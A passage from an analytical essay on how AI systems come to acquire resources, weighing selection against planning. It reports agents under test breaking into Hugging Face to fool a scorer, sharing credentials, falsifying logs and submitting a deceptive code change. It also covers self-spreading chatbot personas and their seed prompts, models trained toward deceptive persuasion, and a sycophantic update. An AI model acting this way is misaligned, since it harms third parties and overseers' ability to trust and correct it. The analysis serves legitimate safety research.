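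Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent gave. A month earlier, in July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

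| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

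Further evidence of planning, beyond the agents' stated reasons, is that they acted on a false belief about the test. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. The attack was useless to them, but it made sense given what they believed. A habit of breaking into servers is a poor explanation for the attack, since a habit wouldn't depend on how the agents thought this test was scored.

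One agent's behaviour was close to a devaluation test. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the second part of the name) and coordinated much of the work on cheating. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs and assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack. Activity across the group also fell on July 12, but that is much weaker evidence, because many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at about the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

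Another agent considered a risky experiment that might have given the others information about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment would be useful in less than 5 percent of cases and had perhaps a 20 percent or greater chance of spoiling its own result, so it dropped the idea.

Many of the other agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and mainly hoped to find something interesting. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own scores so that the rest could learn from the results. This is strange behaviour for an agent whose only goal is to pass its own test. Several of them believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, so they had little to lose, and one reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. But others gave up something they still valued, or said they were acting out of altruism. Training may explain some of this, since one researcher noted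 that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings.

The evidence therefore suggests that the agents planned, but for different ends. Most sought access because they thought it would help them, or agents like them, get passing scores. The 66 agents interested in shared infrastructure or credentials come closest to what Bostrom's thesis predicts, but they all had the same kind of task, so the incident does not test the thesis.

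### How the attack spread

OpenAI's copying of agents can't explain the growth of the attack. The company launched more agents on July 10 and 11, but it didn't detect the suspicious activity until July 19, so it can't have chosen them for attacking Hugging Face. On July 11, the share of the board's active agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. If the same agents had been running throughout, the entire rise would count toward the transmission term, because no agent would have left more successors than any other.

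The 700 attackers are not independent cases. Nearly all ran on one model, so a quirk of that model's training would show up in hundreds of transcripts. They had also been reading each other's messages.

The messages clearly affected what the agents did. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to get further into the company's systems. After a second agent reproduced this and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Messages could also restrain agents. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

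But agents can arrive at the same practice separately, and you can't tell whether they did from a count of how many use it. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox on the board for messages from other agents, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent found the board too crowded and created an inbox, apparently without knowing about the first. The idea then began to spread. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came roughly eight hours after the second inbox, when an agent looked at someone else's inbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made one for itself. They could tell invention from copying because they had each agent's reasoning and a record of what it had read.

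Some practices also spread better than others. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, but hardly any other agents adopted their methods. Another agent then posted a documented, easy-to-use package, and the practice eventually appeared in at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the earlier versions failed to spread, and the times they reconstructed for these events may be wrong. If the documentation made the difference, then practices underwent selection on the board without anyone choosing which agents to keep.

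The board also produced something like a lineage. The agent that started it was running out of budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Instructions passed from agent to agent without any change to the model's weights or any decision by a deployer.

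OpenAI's report traces the agents' idea of building a message board to May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the exchange grew. As far as OpenAI's records show, the idea first arose in a single agent's reasoning.

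By July, training could have made agents more likely to look for a message board. On July 6, OpenAI moved its agents to a fresh copy of the software service, which erased the old messages. By the afternoon of July 8, less than a day after the first of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied began running, some agents were communicating again. They could not have learned how from earlier messages, but OpenAI says that the internal model's agents had trained while the earlier board existed. If agents that used that board earned more reward, training would have strengthened the tendency to look for one.

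The agent that started the main July board did so after reasoning that other agents might have related tasks. That doesn't rule out an effect of training, which can make an idea come to mind more readily without leaving any memory of where it came from. A better test would be to give the same tasks to a version of the model from before May and measure how often its agents try to contact each other. The small share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the board can't replace this comparison, because nobody has published how many Sol agents were tested.

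OpenAI could also check its training records to see whether episodes with messages earned more reward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, so any such reward could have influenced the models for weeks. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR had proposed investigations of this question in an earlier post. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted them to establish which motives drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

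### Reasoning traces as evidence

Most of what we know about the agents' motives comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. In them, the agents wrote openly about cheating and often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. At least 20 percent expressed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The traces also fit what agents did next. For example, the agent that calculated the risk of its experiment deleted the experiment minutes before submitting.

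An agent's stated reason for joining may still not be the real cause. By July 11 the board was full of talk about the scorer, and an agent that had just read hundreds of such messages would probably mention the scorer whatever its real reason was. The table's figure of 97 agents out of 100 could therefore overstate how many joined because of the scorer. Agents that wrote about helping "the collective" may likewise have been repeating a term they had read on the board.

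A second problem is that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They had to because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under an innocuous description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught some errors and expect that they missed others. They saw no specific sign that Sol had misled them deliberately, but they couldn't rule it out.

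About 7 percent of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, which is why many of the quotations are paraphrases. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

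Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the investigators never had access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so nobody could rerun the agents with one detail changed. With access, researchers could run a simple experiment, telling half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag and the other half that it also reads transcripts. If the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to fool the scorer, those in the first group should submit the flag without attacking. If they attacked anyway, their stated reason would look like a rationalisation.

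Traces could also become less useful as models change. One commenter on the report worried that coordination among many agents might not be visible in any single transcript, especially if a sympathetic model writes the summaries that people read. Another found the agents' reasoning harder to read than before, though still reasonably legible, and thought developers could train models to write more clearly. The same commenter warned against penalising a model for cheating in its traces while also rewarding it for completing the task, because the model then does best by cheating without writing about it. An observer who wants to use traces as evidence of planning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

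### Placing the incidents in the four-way table

Where each incident belongs among the four combinations of selection and planning evidence depends on what the observer treats as an individual.

| Incident and unit | Selection term | Planning evidence | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, as one deployed system among others | No sign of one | Weak | Probably neither mechanism |
| ROME, behaviours during training | Unknown | Weak | Selection inside the model, if mining earned more reward |
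| Hugging Face, agents under test | About zero | Fairly strong | Optimization-driven acquisition |
| Hugging Face, practices on the message board | Probably positive | Fairly strong | Both mechanisms |

ROME's placement is provisional. The evidence on planning is weak because the developers published so little of what ROME wrote, and a single trace in which ROME explained what the coins were for could change the placement. Comparing the rewards for episodes with and without mining would settle what belongs in the second row, and the developers may well still have those rewards.

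Looking at the agents better explains why the Hugging Face attack happened, while looking at the practices better explains why it grew so fast. These explanations are compatible because agents mostly copied a practice after reasoning that it would be useful. Removing the message board would probably have kept the attack much smaller, but agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to look for access.

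The selection term for the agents is about zero only during the week of the attack. OpenAI deactivated the internal model afterwards, which selected against the system that had done most of the attacking. Whether this made the behaviour rarer depends on how much the later models inherited from the same data and training methods.

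## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed practices to each other on a message board. In another case, which began in 2025, people did the copying. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reported that it had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name. Many of them then posted texts that could bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) named these characters spiral personas because they were preoccupied with a mystical "Spiral". A persona is a character that a language model plays, and one model can play many.

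Spiral personas acquire resources in the form of human attention and labour. A persona might urge its user to spread it as part of a plan to survive. But personas that happen to encourage reposting would become common even without such a plan.

### From awakening to reposting

Lopez describes a typical life cycle, though its timing and order vary. Someone talks at length with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, until a persona seems to emerge. The user introduces it on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that the persona wrote. Posts about the user's earlier interests taper off, and the chatbot soon writes most of what the account posts.

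Many pairs then start a project. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, Lopez puts the share at about 30 percent of cases. Some of the projects are forums, websites or campaigns for AI rights. Others produce texts for recreating personas:

- A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot.
- A spore is a collection of information that defines one particular persona, so that a user can recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model.

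Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, and about half worked. Users have moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and Lopez thinks the persona often suggested the move. A successful persona therefore gains its user's time, the user's unpaid work as its publisher, and a place on other models. Some manifestos also state the aim of getting into the training data of future models.

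Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, a few after that, and then a surge at the start of April. She mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on March 27. Users also credit a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI released it on April 10, after the surge had begun. Such a sudden start on one model suggests that the model changed, but the timing isn't conclusive, because the copiers in random code also took over abruptly once they had appeared.

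### Lopez's sample

Lopez collected her cases by hand, reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She used no AI assistance, in case it sabotaged the research. This method helped her discover and describe the pattern, but it can't show how common the personas are or what makes them spread. She had few full transcripts, so she mostly saw what users had chosen to publish. She also reports that heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism predict who is affected, but she had no comparison group of similar Reddit users without such a persona.

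A search of public posts will also find mostly personas that encourage posting, even if such personas are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 personas with one user each, and 100 of them urge their users to post about them. If half of those 100 users post, and 1 percent of the other 900 do, the researcher finds 50 personas that encourage posting and nine that don't. About 85 percent of the sample would appear to be trying to spread, although only 10 percent of all the personas encourage posting and none has copied another.

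Two similar personas may have no common ancestor except the model. Lopez estimates very roughly that people started 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between April 1 and August 7, 2025. If one in a million drifted into a spiral persona by itself, there would have been about 15,800 cases without any seed. CivAI reports that most cases did seem to start spontaneously, and that GPT-4o needs little prompting to produce Spiral themes in consistent terms.

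### Emergent or agentic parasites

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user. She leaves open whether such parasites are emergent, meaning patterns that the AI stumbled into and that happen to perpetuate themselves, or agentic, meaning that they spread themselves deliberately. She thinks most cases are more likely emergent, but that some look very much like the work of an agent.

The most suggestive evidence for planning is a conversation between two personas in base64, a simple encoding that most people can't read at sight. Lopez decoded it and found rules for non-violence, along with a schedule for spreading the personas through three posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on Medium. New recruits were to paste a seed into several AI systems and report what happened. However, a model playing the founder of a movement would write the same plan, and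 Lopez doesn't report that anyone followed the schedule.

The response to moderation is also ambiguous. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut these posts down, but this did little to deter the users, many of whom set up their own forums for AI-written posts. Posting where moderators will delete the post looks like a habit. Founding a new forum looks more like an adjustment to an obstacle, but the public record doesn't show whether the persona or the user thought of it.

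A commenter on Lopez's essay pointed out that users have their own reasons for reposting. Someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to studying Christianity as a text that reproduces itself, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Here the users do the planning, like the managers in the imagined firm who copy agents for their own reasons. Texts that people find moving will spread whether or not any AI system wants them to.

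Self-copying text can also arise without people. Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, let language models talk only to themselves or to each other. These conversations tended to produce prompts that make any model receiving them reply with something similar. A seed producing more seeds is therefore weak evidence of a goal.

### Douglas's predictions

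In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asks what we should expect to see if the comparison with parasites holds. He first argues that the replicator, the thing that gets copied, is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. In his view, the persona is a symptom of this pattern rather than the replicator itself.

If Douglas is right, a persona's intentions can differ from the effects of the pattern behind it. A persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and exhausts its users. Asking the persona about its goals would then reveal little about why it became common.

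In a footnote, Douglas suggests that prions may be an even better analogy than viruses. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold and can arise spontaneously. A seed that worked like a prion would carry little information, because it would mostly trigger something the model could already do.

Douglas's predictions, from February 2026, rest on a trade-off in biology. A parasite that takes more from its host may spread faster, but it risks disabling the host before it has spread. Similarly, a persona that depends on a relationship lasting months needs a user who can still function, while one that spreads through training data only needs someone to upload a manifesto. Douglas therefore expects variants to specialise.

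| Prediction | Timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variants specialise in different ways of spreading, such as long relationships, Reddit posts or messages between AI systems | Within about a year | The same dynamics, style and audience everywhere in late 2026, or many personas that use several routes at once |
| Features that help transmission stay common, such as seeking continuity, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols drifts | None given | Decoration that stays the same although it doesn't help |
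| Personas become harder to detect once developers or platforms suppress them | Perhaps months after suppression begins | Suppression with no evasive variants afterwards |
| Very mild and very harmful cases both persist, while the middle thins out | None given | Harm that clusters in the middle |

Douglas states what would count against the first prediction, and the other entries in the last column follow from the predictions themselves. In his view, uniformity in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and personas that mix several routes would count against the parasite comparison as a whole. He says differentiation may take longer if few people are affected, because there would be fewer rounds of copying. He is least sure of the fourth prediction.

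Uniformity does not rule out selection, which can also keep a population uniform when one style works best. One commenter argued that a recognisable style may help a pattern spread, since people warm to what is familiar. Variants could also diverge without selection, because users with different interests ask their chatbots for different characters.

### The objection that AI systems can redesign the texts

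Another commenter objected that natural parasites adapt through selection because they have no better method. An AI system with a good model of its audience could improve a seed directly, without waiting for chance variants to succeed or fail. Douglas had listed this possibility among the ways the comparison might fail. In the Price equation, such improvements would count as transmission.

A reply, apparently from Douglas, rejects the choice between selection and careful design. People once kept ways of preparing food because they worked, without knowing why, so culture improved mostly by people trying things and keeping what worked. He tentatively expects any single AI's reasoning to cover only a small part of what many users and chatbots try between them. He also expects selection to matter most when people are screening for bad intentions, because it would then favour personas that mean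 well and happen to spread.

A third commenter doubted that the seeds and spores matter much. He thought training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual conversation with receptive users. That would be selection inside the model, as ROME's mining would be if it earned reward. His main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone.

### Evidence on the predictions

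Testing the first prediction would require counting the variants and the routes they use, and the evidence from the summer of 2026 bears on it only indirectly. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes the spiral as a motif that has become central in these communities. That counts slightly against the idea that decorative features drift, but personas that share a symbol can still spread in very different ways.

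*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that cause the AI agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one experiment, an agent carrying such an idea exchanged messages with an agent that had never seen it. Agents that adopted the idea then exchanged messages with new agents, for up to ten rounds. The agents lost their memory of each conversation, so the idea could survive only in the files they saved. The researchers created the starting texts by testing many candidates and having a language model rewrite the most successful, which combined selection with design.

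Some of the texts kept spreading just as well while their original message faded. In one chain that began with a text about AI rights, the position on rights disappeared and only the idea of a chain of minds recognising each other survived. This fits Douglas's second prediction, since the surviving part linked one agent to the next.

But the style was more stable than he expected. Language about resonance, mirrors and echoes kept appearing in texts that the researchers had evolved separately to promote unrelated ideas. The model that rewrote the texts may have introduced some of it. Even so, the result suggests that shared vocabulary is poor evidence of common descent, since models tend to use these words whenever an idea is meant to spread.

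The evidence supports Douglas's third prediction less well. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to some agents' instructions, and those agents became almost immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to evolve texts that could overcome it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. However, the agents in these experiments had no human users to persuade, and the search for ways around the warning was short compared with what thousands of people could try over a year.

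### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o come close to a natural experiment, because the company removed the model that seems to have started most cases, restored it, then removed it again. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and brought it back after users protested. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whatever model the user had selected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

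If the model's own tendencies produce spiral personas, new cases should nearly stop when the model is withdrawn. If the seed texts produce them, new cases should continue wherever the seeds work on other models, perhaps after a dip while variants that suit those models become common.

The personas did decline. CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since August 2025. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, someone who appears to be Lopez dates this count to December. A moderator of a forum about AI risk had the impression, without having analysed any data, that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level.

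The decline is hard to attribute to the August removal, which lasted only a few days. By December, users could select GPT-4o again, although under the switching rule an emotional conversation might be switched to a different model. Some decline was likely anyway, because Lopez chose accounts that were active when she found them, and people lose interest over time. A comparison with accounts devoted to another chatbot hobby would show how much of the decline is ordinary. The count also covers existing cases, although the two explanations differ most about new ones. Lopez found some cases that seemed to have started after August 7, but she doesn't give a rate.

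Even a complete collapse after February wouldn't rule out copying. Tierra's parasites died when their hosts became scarce, although selection had spread them. Seeds that became common because they worked on GPT-4o could likewise disappear with it. Comparing the texts that survived with those that vanished would be more informative, as would checking whether the survivors had already been leaving more copies on other models.

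The two removals could also provide some evidence about planning. The first came without notice, but users and their chatbots had two weeks to prepare for the second. A persona trying to survive would have asked its user for a spore, or for a move to another model, more often during those two weeks. Selection has no foresight, so it would not cause such a rise. But the users had also read the announcement, and many would have saved their favourite personas without being asked. Private chats could show whether the user or the persona raised the subject first.

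The campaign to restore GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it might seem. A persona whose users persuade a company to keep running its model has gained something valuable, and CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that GPT-4o had written many of the messages he received asking for its return. But users who wanted the model back might well have asked it to draft their messages. Users also had reasons other than spiral personas to want it back. Wu collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign and found that users also doubted whether the replacement was adequate. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts, found users who had built their work around GPT-4o's habits and saw its removal as the loss of that effort.

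Rerunning the model as it was during the surge would help, but outside researchers can't do this. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version that OpenAI offers developers dates from November 2024, before the surge. OpenAI withdrew the continually updated version on February 17, 2026, without releasing a dated copy. If the company gave researchers a version from April 2025, they could send the same opening messages to it and to the November 2024 version, and count how often each produces a spiral persona without a seed.

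### Data that would separate copying from planning

A better study would start with dated texts. Reddit records when each post appeared, but a researcher would also need archived copies of deleted posts and of seeds that nobody used, because a collection of only successful texts can't show what made them successful.

The next step is to build a family tree of the seeds. Unusual phrases or misspellings that seeds share could show how they descend from one another, just as shared copying errors do for medieval manuscripts. Spirals and mirrors are no use for this because GPT-4o produces them unprompted. Asking users where they found a seed would help to check the tree. If most personas had no ancestor among the texts, copying would explain little of the surge.

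With a tree, the researcher can measure copying rates by variant and apply the Price equation. Suppose 50 seeds are in circulation one month, and ten include a request to repost. Each of those ten leads to four new seeds, and each of the other 40 leads to one. If every copy were faithful, the share with a request would rise from 20 to 50 percent. But if half of the new seeds from the group of 40 gain a request that their parents lacked, the share rises to 75 percent, with 30 points of the increase due to selection and 25 to transmission.

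Researchers could use chat records to explain those 25 points. The user may have added the request, or the model may have introduced it while paraphrasing. If the persona proposed the request and explained that it would bring more copies, that would be some evidence of planning, though the persona could still be acting out a story.

Lopez's persona archive makes a devaluation test possible. She invites users to submit their personas and hopes to run them there one day if she can find funding. An experimenter could recreate a set of personas in fresh chats, with no one reposting anything, and tell half of them that the archive already holds a complete copy and will keep running it. The other half would hear unrelated news. If personas ask users to spread them because they are trying to survive, the first group should make fewer such requests than the second. If it doesn't, the requests are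 more likely to be a habit inherited from a seed or from GPT-4o's training.

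## Deployers' choices as a source of selection

Spiral personas spread because individual users reposted them. Developers and firms copy AI systems on a much larger scale, and they usually know what they want from them. They download and adapt a model, retrain it on whatever pleased customers, or release one of two versions and drop the other. Any of these could make resource acquisition more common, but only some count as selection between systems.

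### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of AI models. Developers who adapt a model can record its parent in a tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models in the collection at the time and used these tags to assemble family trees. Most links in the trees are of three kinds. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, quantization stores its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, and an adapter adds a small set of extra weights. Developers can also merge models, which gives the result more than one parent.

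The family tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, 13 of them quantized, and only two of the 18 have children. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. Copying is therefore very unequal, but this changes a trait's average only if the models with many descendants differ from the rest in that trait.

To test whether related models share traits, the researchers measured how much the labels on pairs of fine-tuned models overlapped, giving rare labels more weight. The labels included each model's licence, languages and task. Related models were much more alike than models paired at random, and the similarity generally weakened with distance in the family tree.

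Models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. If one label changes at random in each of two siblings, each differs from the parent in one place and usually from the other sibling in two. If the same change occurs in both, they differ from the parent but match each other. So developers adapting the same parent tended to change it in the same ways.

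Laufer and colleagues then looked for a direction in these changes. They ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many licence changes as possible went from an earlier licence in the order to a later one. This ordering fitted 84 percent of the changes, whereas even the best ordering would fit only about half if the changes had no preferred direction.

| Trait | Typical change from parent to child |
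|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15 percent of 320,065 cases, mostly from restrictive company licences toward permissive ones |
| Task | Changes in 23 percent of cases, mostly from basic processing toward text generation and then classification |
| Languages | From many languages to one or a few, usually including English |
| Documentation | The child's is about half as long, and about 30 percent of adapted models have text that mentions automatic generation |

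The researchers suggest that markets and the habits of open-source developers cause these trends. That may be right, but every row of the table compares child models with their own parents, so these changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The trends would look the same if every model left the same number of descendants. The documentation row may have a simpler cause, since the researchers suspect that developers' software tools write much of that text by default.

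Selection could even favour restrictive licences while their share falls. Suppose that 50 of 100 parent models have restrictive licences and leave three children each, because famous companies made them, while the other 50 have permissive licences and leave one child each. With faithful copying, selection would raise the restrictive share from 50 to 75 percent. If developers switch 90 of the 150 children of restrictive parents to permissive licences, this change in transmission lowers the share by 45 points, to 30 percent.

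An observer could calculate the selection term from the same data, because the site records downloads as well as parentage. These two measures of copying can rank models differently. FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, has the most children, but the most downloaded model detects explicit pictures. Downloads better indicate which models people are running now, while the number of children better indicates what later models will inherit.

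The trees include only the parentage that developers recorded, and they show different sizes of the same company's model as unrelated. Changes to the website's forms can also look like changes in the models. More importantly, nobody can tell from a licence or a language label whether a model takes more computing power than it needs. Someone would have to give parent and child models a test like the purchasing agent's, then check whether the acquisitive parents had more descendants.

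### Models trained to win over an audience

The Hugging Face data show what developers changed but not why. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) set up an experiment in which the pressure was known, because an audience's choices determined what two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles.

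For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, each preceded by its reasoning. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message the majority preferred, along with its reasoning, and the researchers discarded the other message. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would think of both messages.

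El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on material that neither had trained on, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50 percent. The other two are the percentages of messages with false claims before and after training.

| Model and method | Sales | Elections | Social media |
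|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1; 0.91 → 1.43 | +2.4; 5.70 → 6.97 | +5.4; 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5; 0.91 → 1.27 | +3.0; 5.70 → 7.23 | +7.5; 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3; 2.28 → 2.41 | +4.2; 5.08 → 6.41 | +2.8; 7.78 → 6.64 |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9; 2.28 → 2.60 | +4.9; 5.08 → 6.41 | +2.4; 7.78 → 5.53 |

When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou also checked one case with real people, who preferred the product descriptions of Llama trained with text feedback to those of the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers preferred them at a very similar rate.

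The link between winning and deceiving is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent. Both increases in deceptive marketing are relative to a low base, and the 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any extra customers, while Llama gained readers on social media and made fewer false claims. The audience may have been rewarding something other than deception, such as vivid writing, that often came with false details.

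In the experiment, audience pressure acted through training rather than through competition between models to be copied. Each model had a single successor, its own retrained version, so the selection term between models is zero and the whole change counts as transmission. Selection did occur at a lower level, between the two candidate messages, much as reward may have selected for mining inside ROME. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the models' evolution was Lamarckian rather than Darwinian.

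Copying could have had a similar but smaller effect. Suppose a firm runs equal numbers of the original Llama agents and the ones trained with text feedback. Each customer compares a pitch from each kind, and the firm then copies both kinds in proportion to the customers they won. The trained agents' share rises from 50 to 56 percent, and the firm's rate of misleading pitches rises from 2.44 to 2.46 percent. Further copying could never raise that rate above 2.60 percent, the trained agents' own rate, but further training might.

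Sales, votes and attention are all resources, though here the models won them for a seller, a candidate or an account holder. El and Zou did not test whether the models misled people in order to win. They could test this by telling a trained model that its next reader is a reviewer who cares only about accuracy. The model should then stop exaggerating if it was doing so to win, but not if it had only learned a style.

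### OpenAI's sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The surge in spiral personas had begun weeks before the update, so the update can't have started it.

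Users' approval influenced the update partly through training. OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to do with memory and fresher data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company added that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

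Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it did well in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the company compares their reactions. Approval helped determine which of two existing variants the company would deploy, so this part of the process was breeder selection between models.

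OpenAI could estimate the effects of optimization and selection separately. It could retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal and measure how much less the model flattered users. It could also check whether the more flattering version usually won in past A/B tests.

The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to relying too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but a month later the user may regret acting on it. The managers of the imagined firm made the same kind of mistake when they counted closed jobs and ignored the bills.

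### The domestication argument

The withdrawal also shows a deployer noticing an unwanted trait and removing it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich expect this to be what normally happens. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that it will therefore favour selfish systems. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it. AI developers look ahead and choose the traits they want, so we can infer little about where the process will lead from the fact that it meets Lewontin's three conditions.

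Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. People put down dogs that attacked them, or at least kept them from breeding. But they bred pit bulls for aggression toward other animals, which confirms that the outcome depends on what breeders want. House cats are partly domesticated at best, since most roam unsupervised.

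Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all favour obedient and helpful AI systems, even ones that are annoyingly eager to please. In his view, deception currently hurts a model's prospects because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases.

Boudry also doubts that a drive for dominance comes with intelligence. For decades, people have selected chess programs for playing strength, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks such a drive must either be programmed or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

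The chess comparison is limited because a chess program has no opportunity to rent machines or open its owner's email. An agent can also gather resources without a lasting drive to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, took another company's resources mainly to pass a test. Boudry's argument is much stronger against the idea that AI systems will seek resources whatever their task.

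The argument also depends on humans supervising how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", that is, reproduce without human supervision.

### From breeder selection to ecosystem selection

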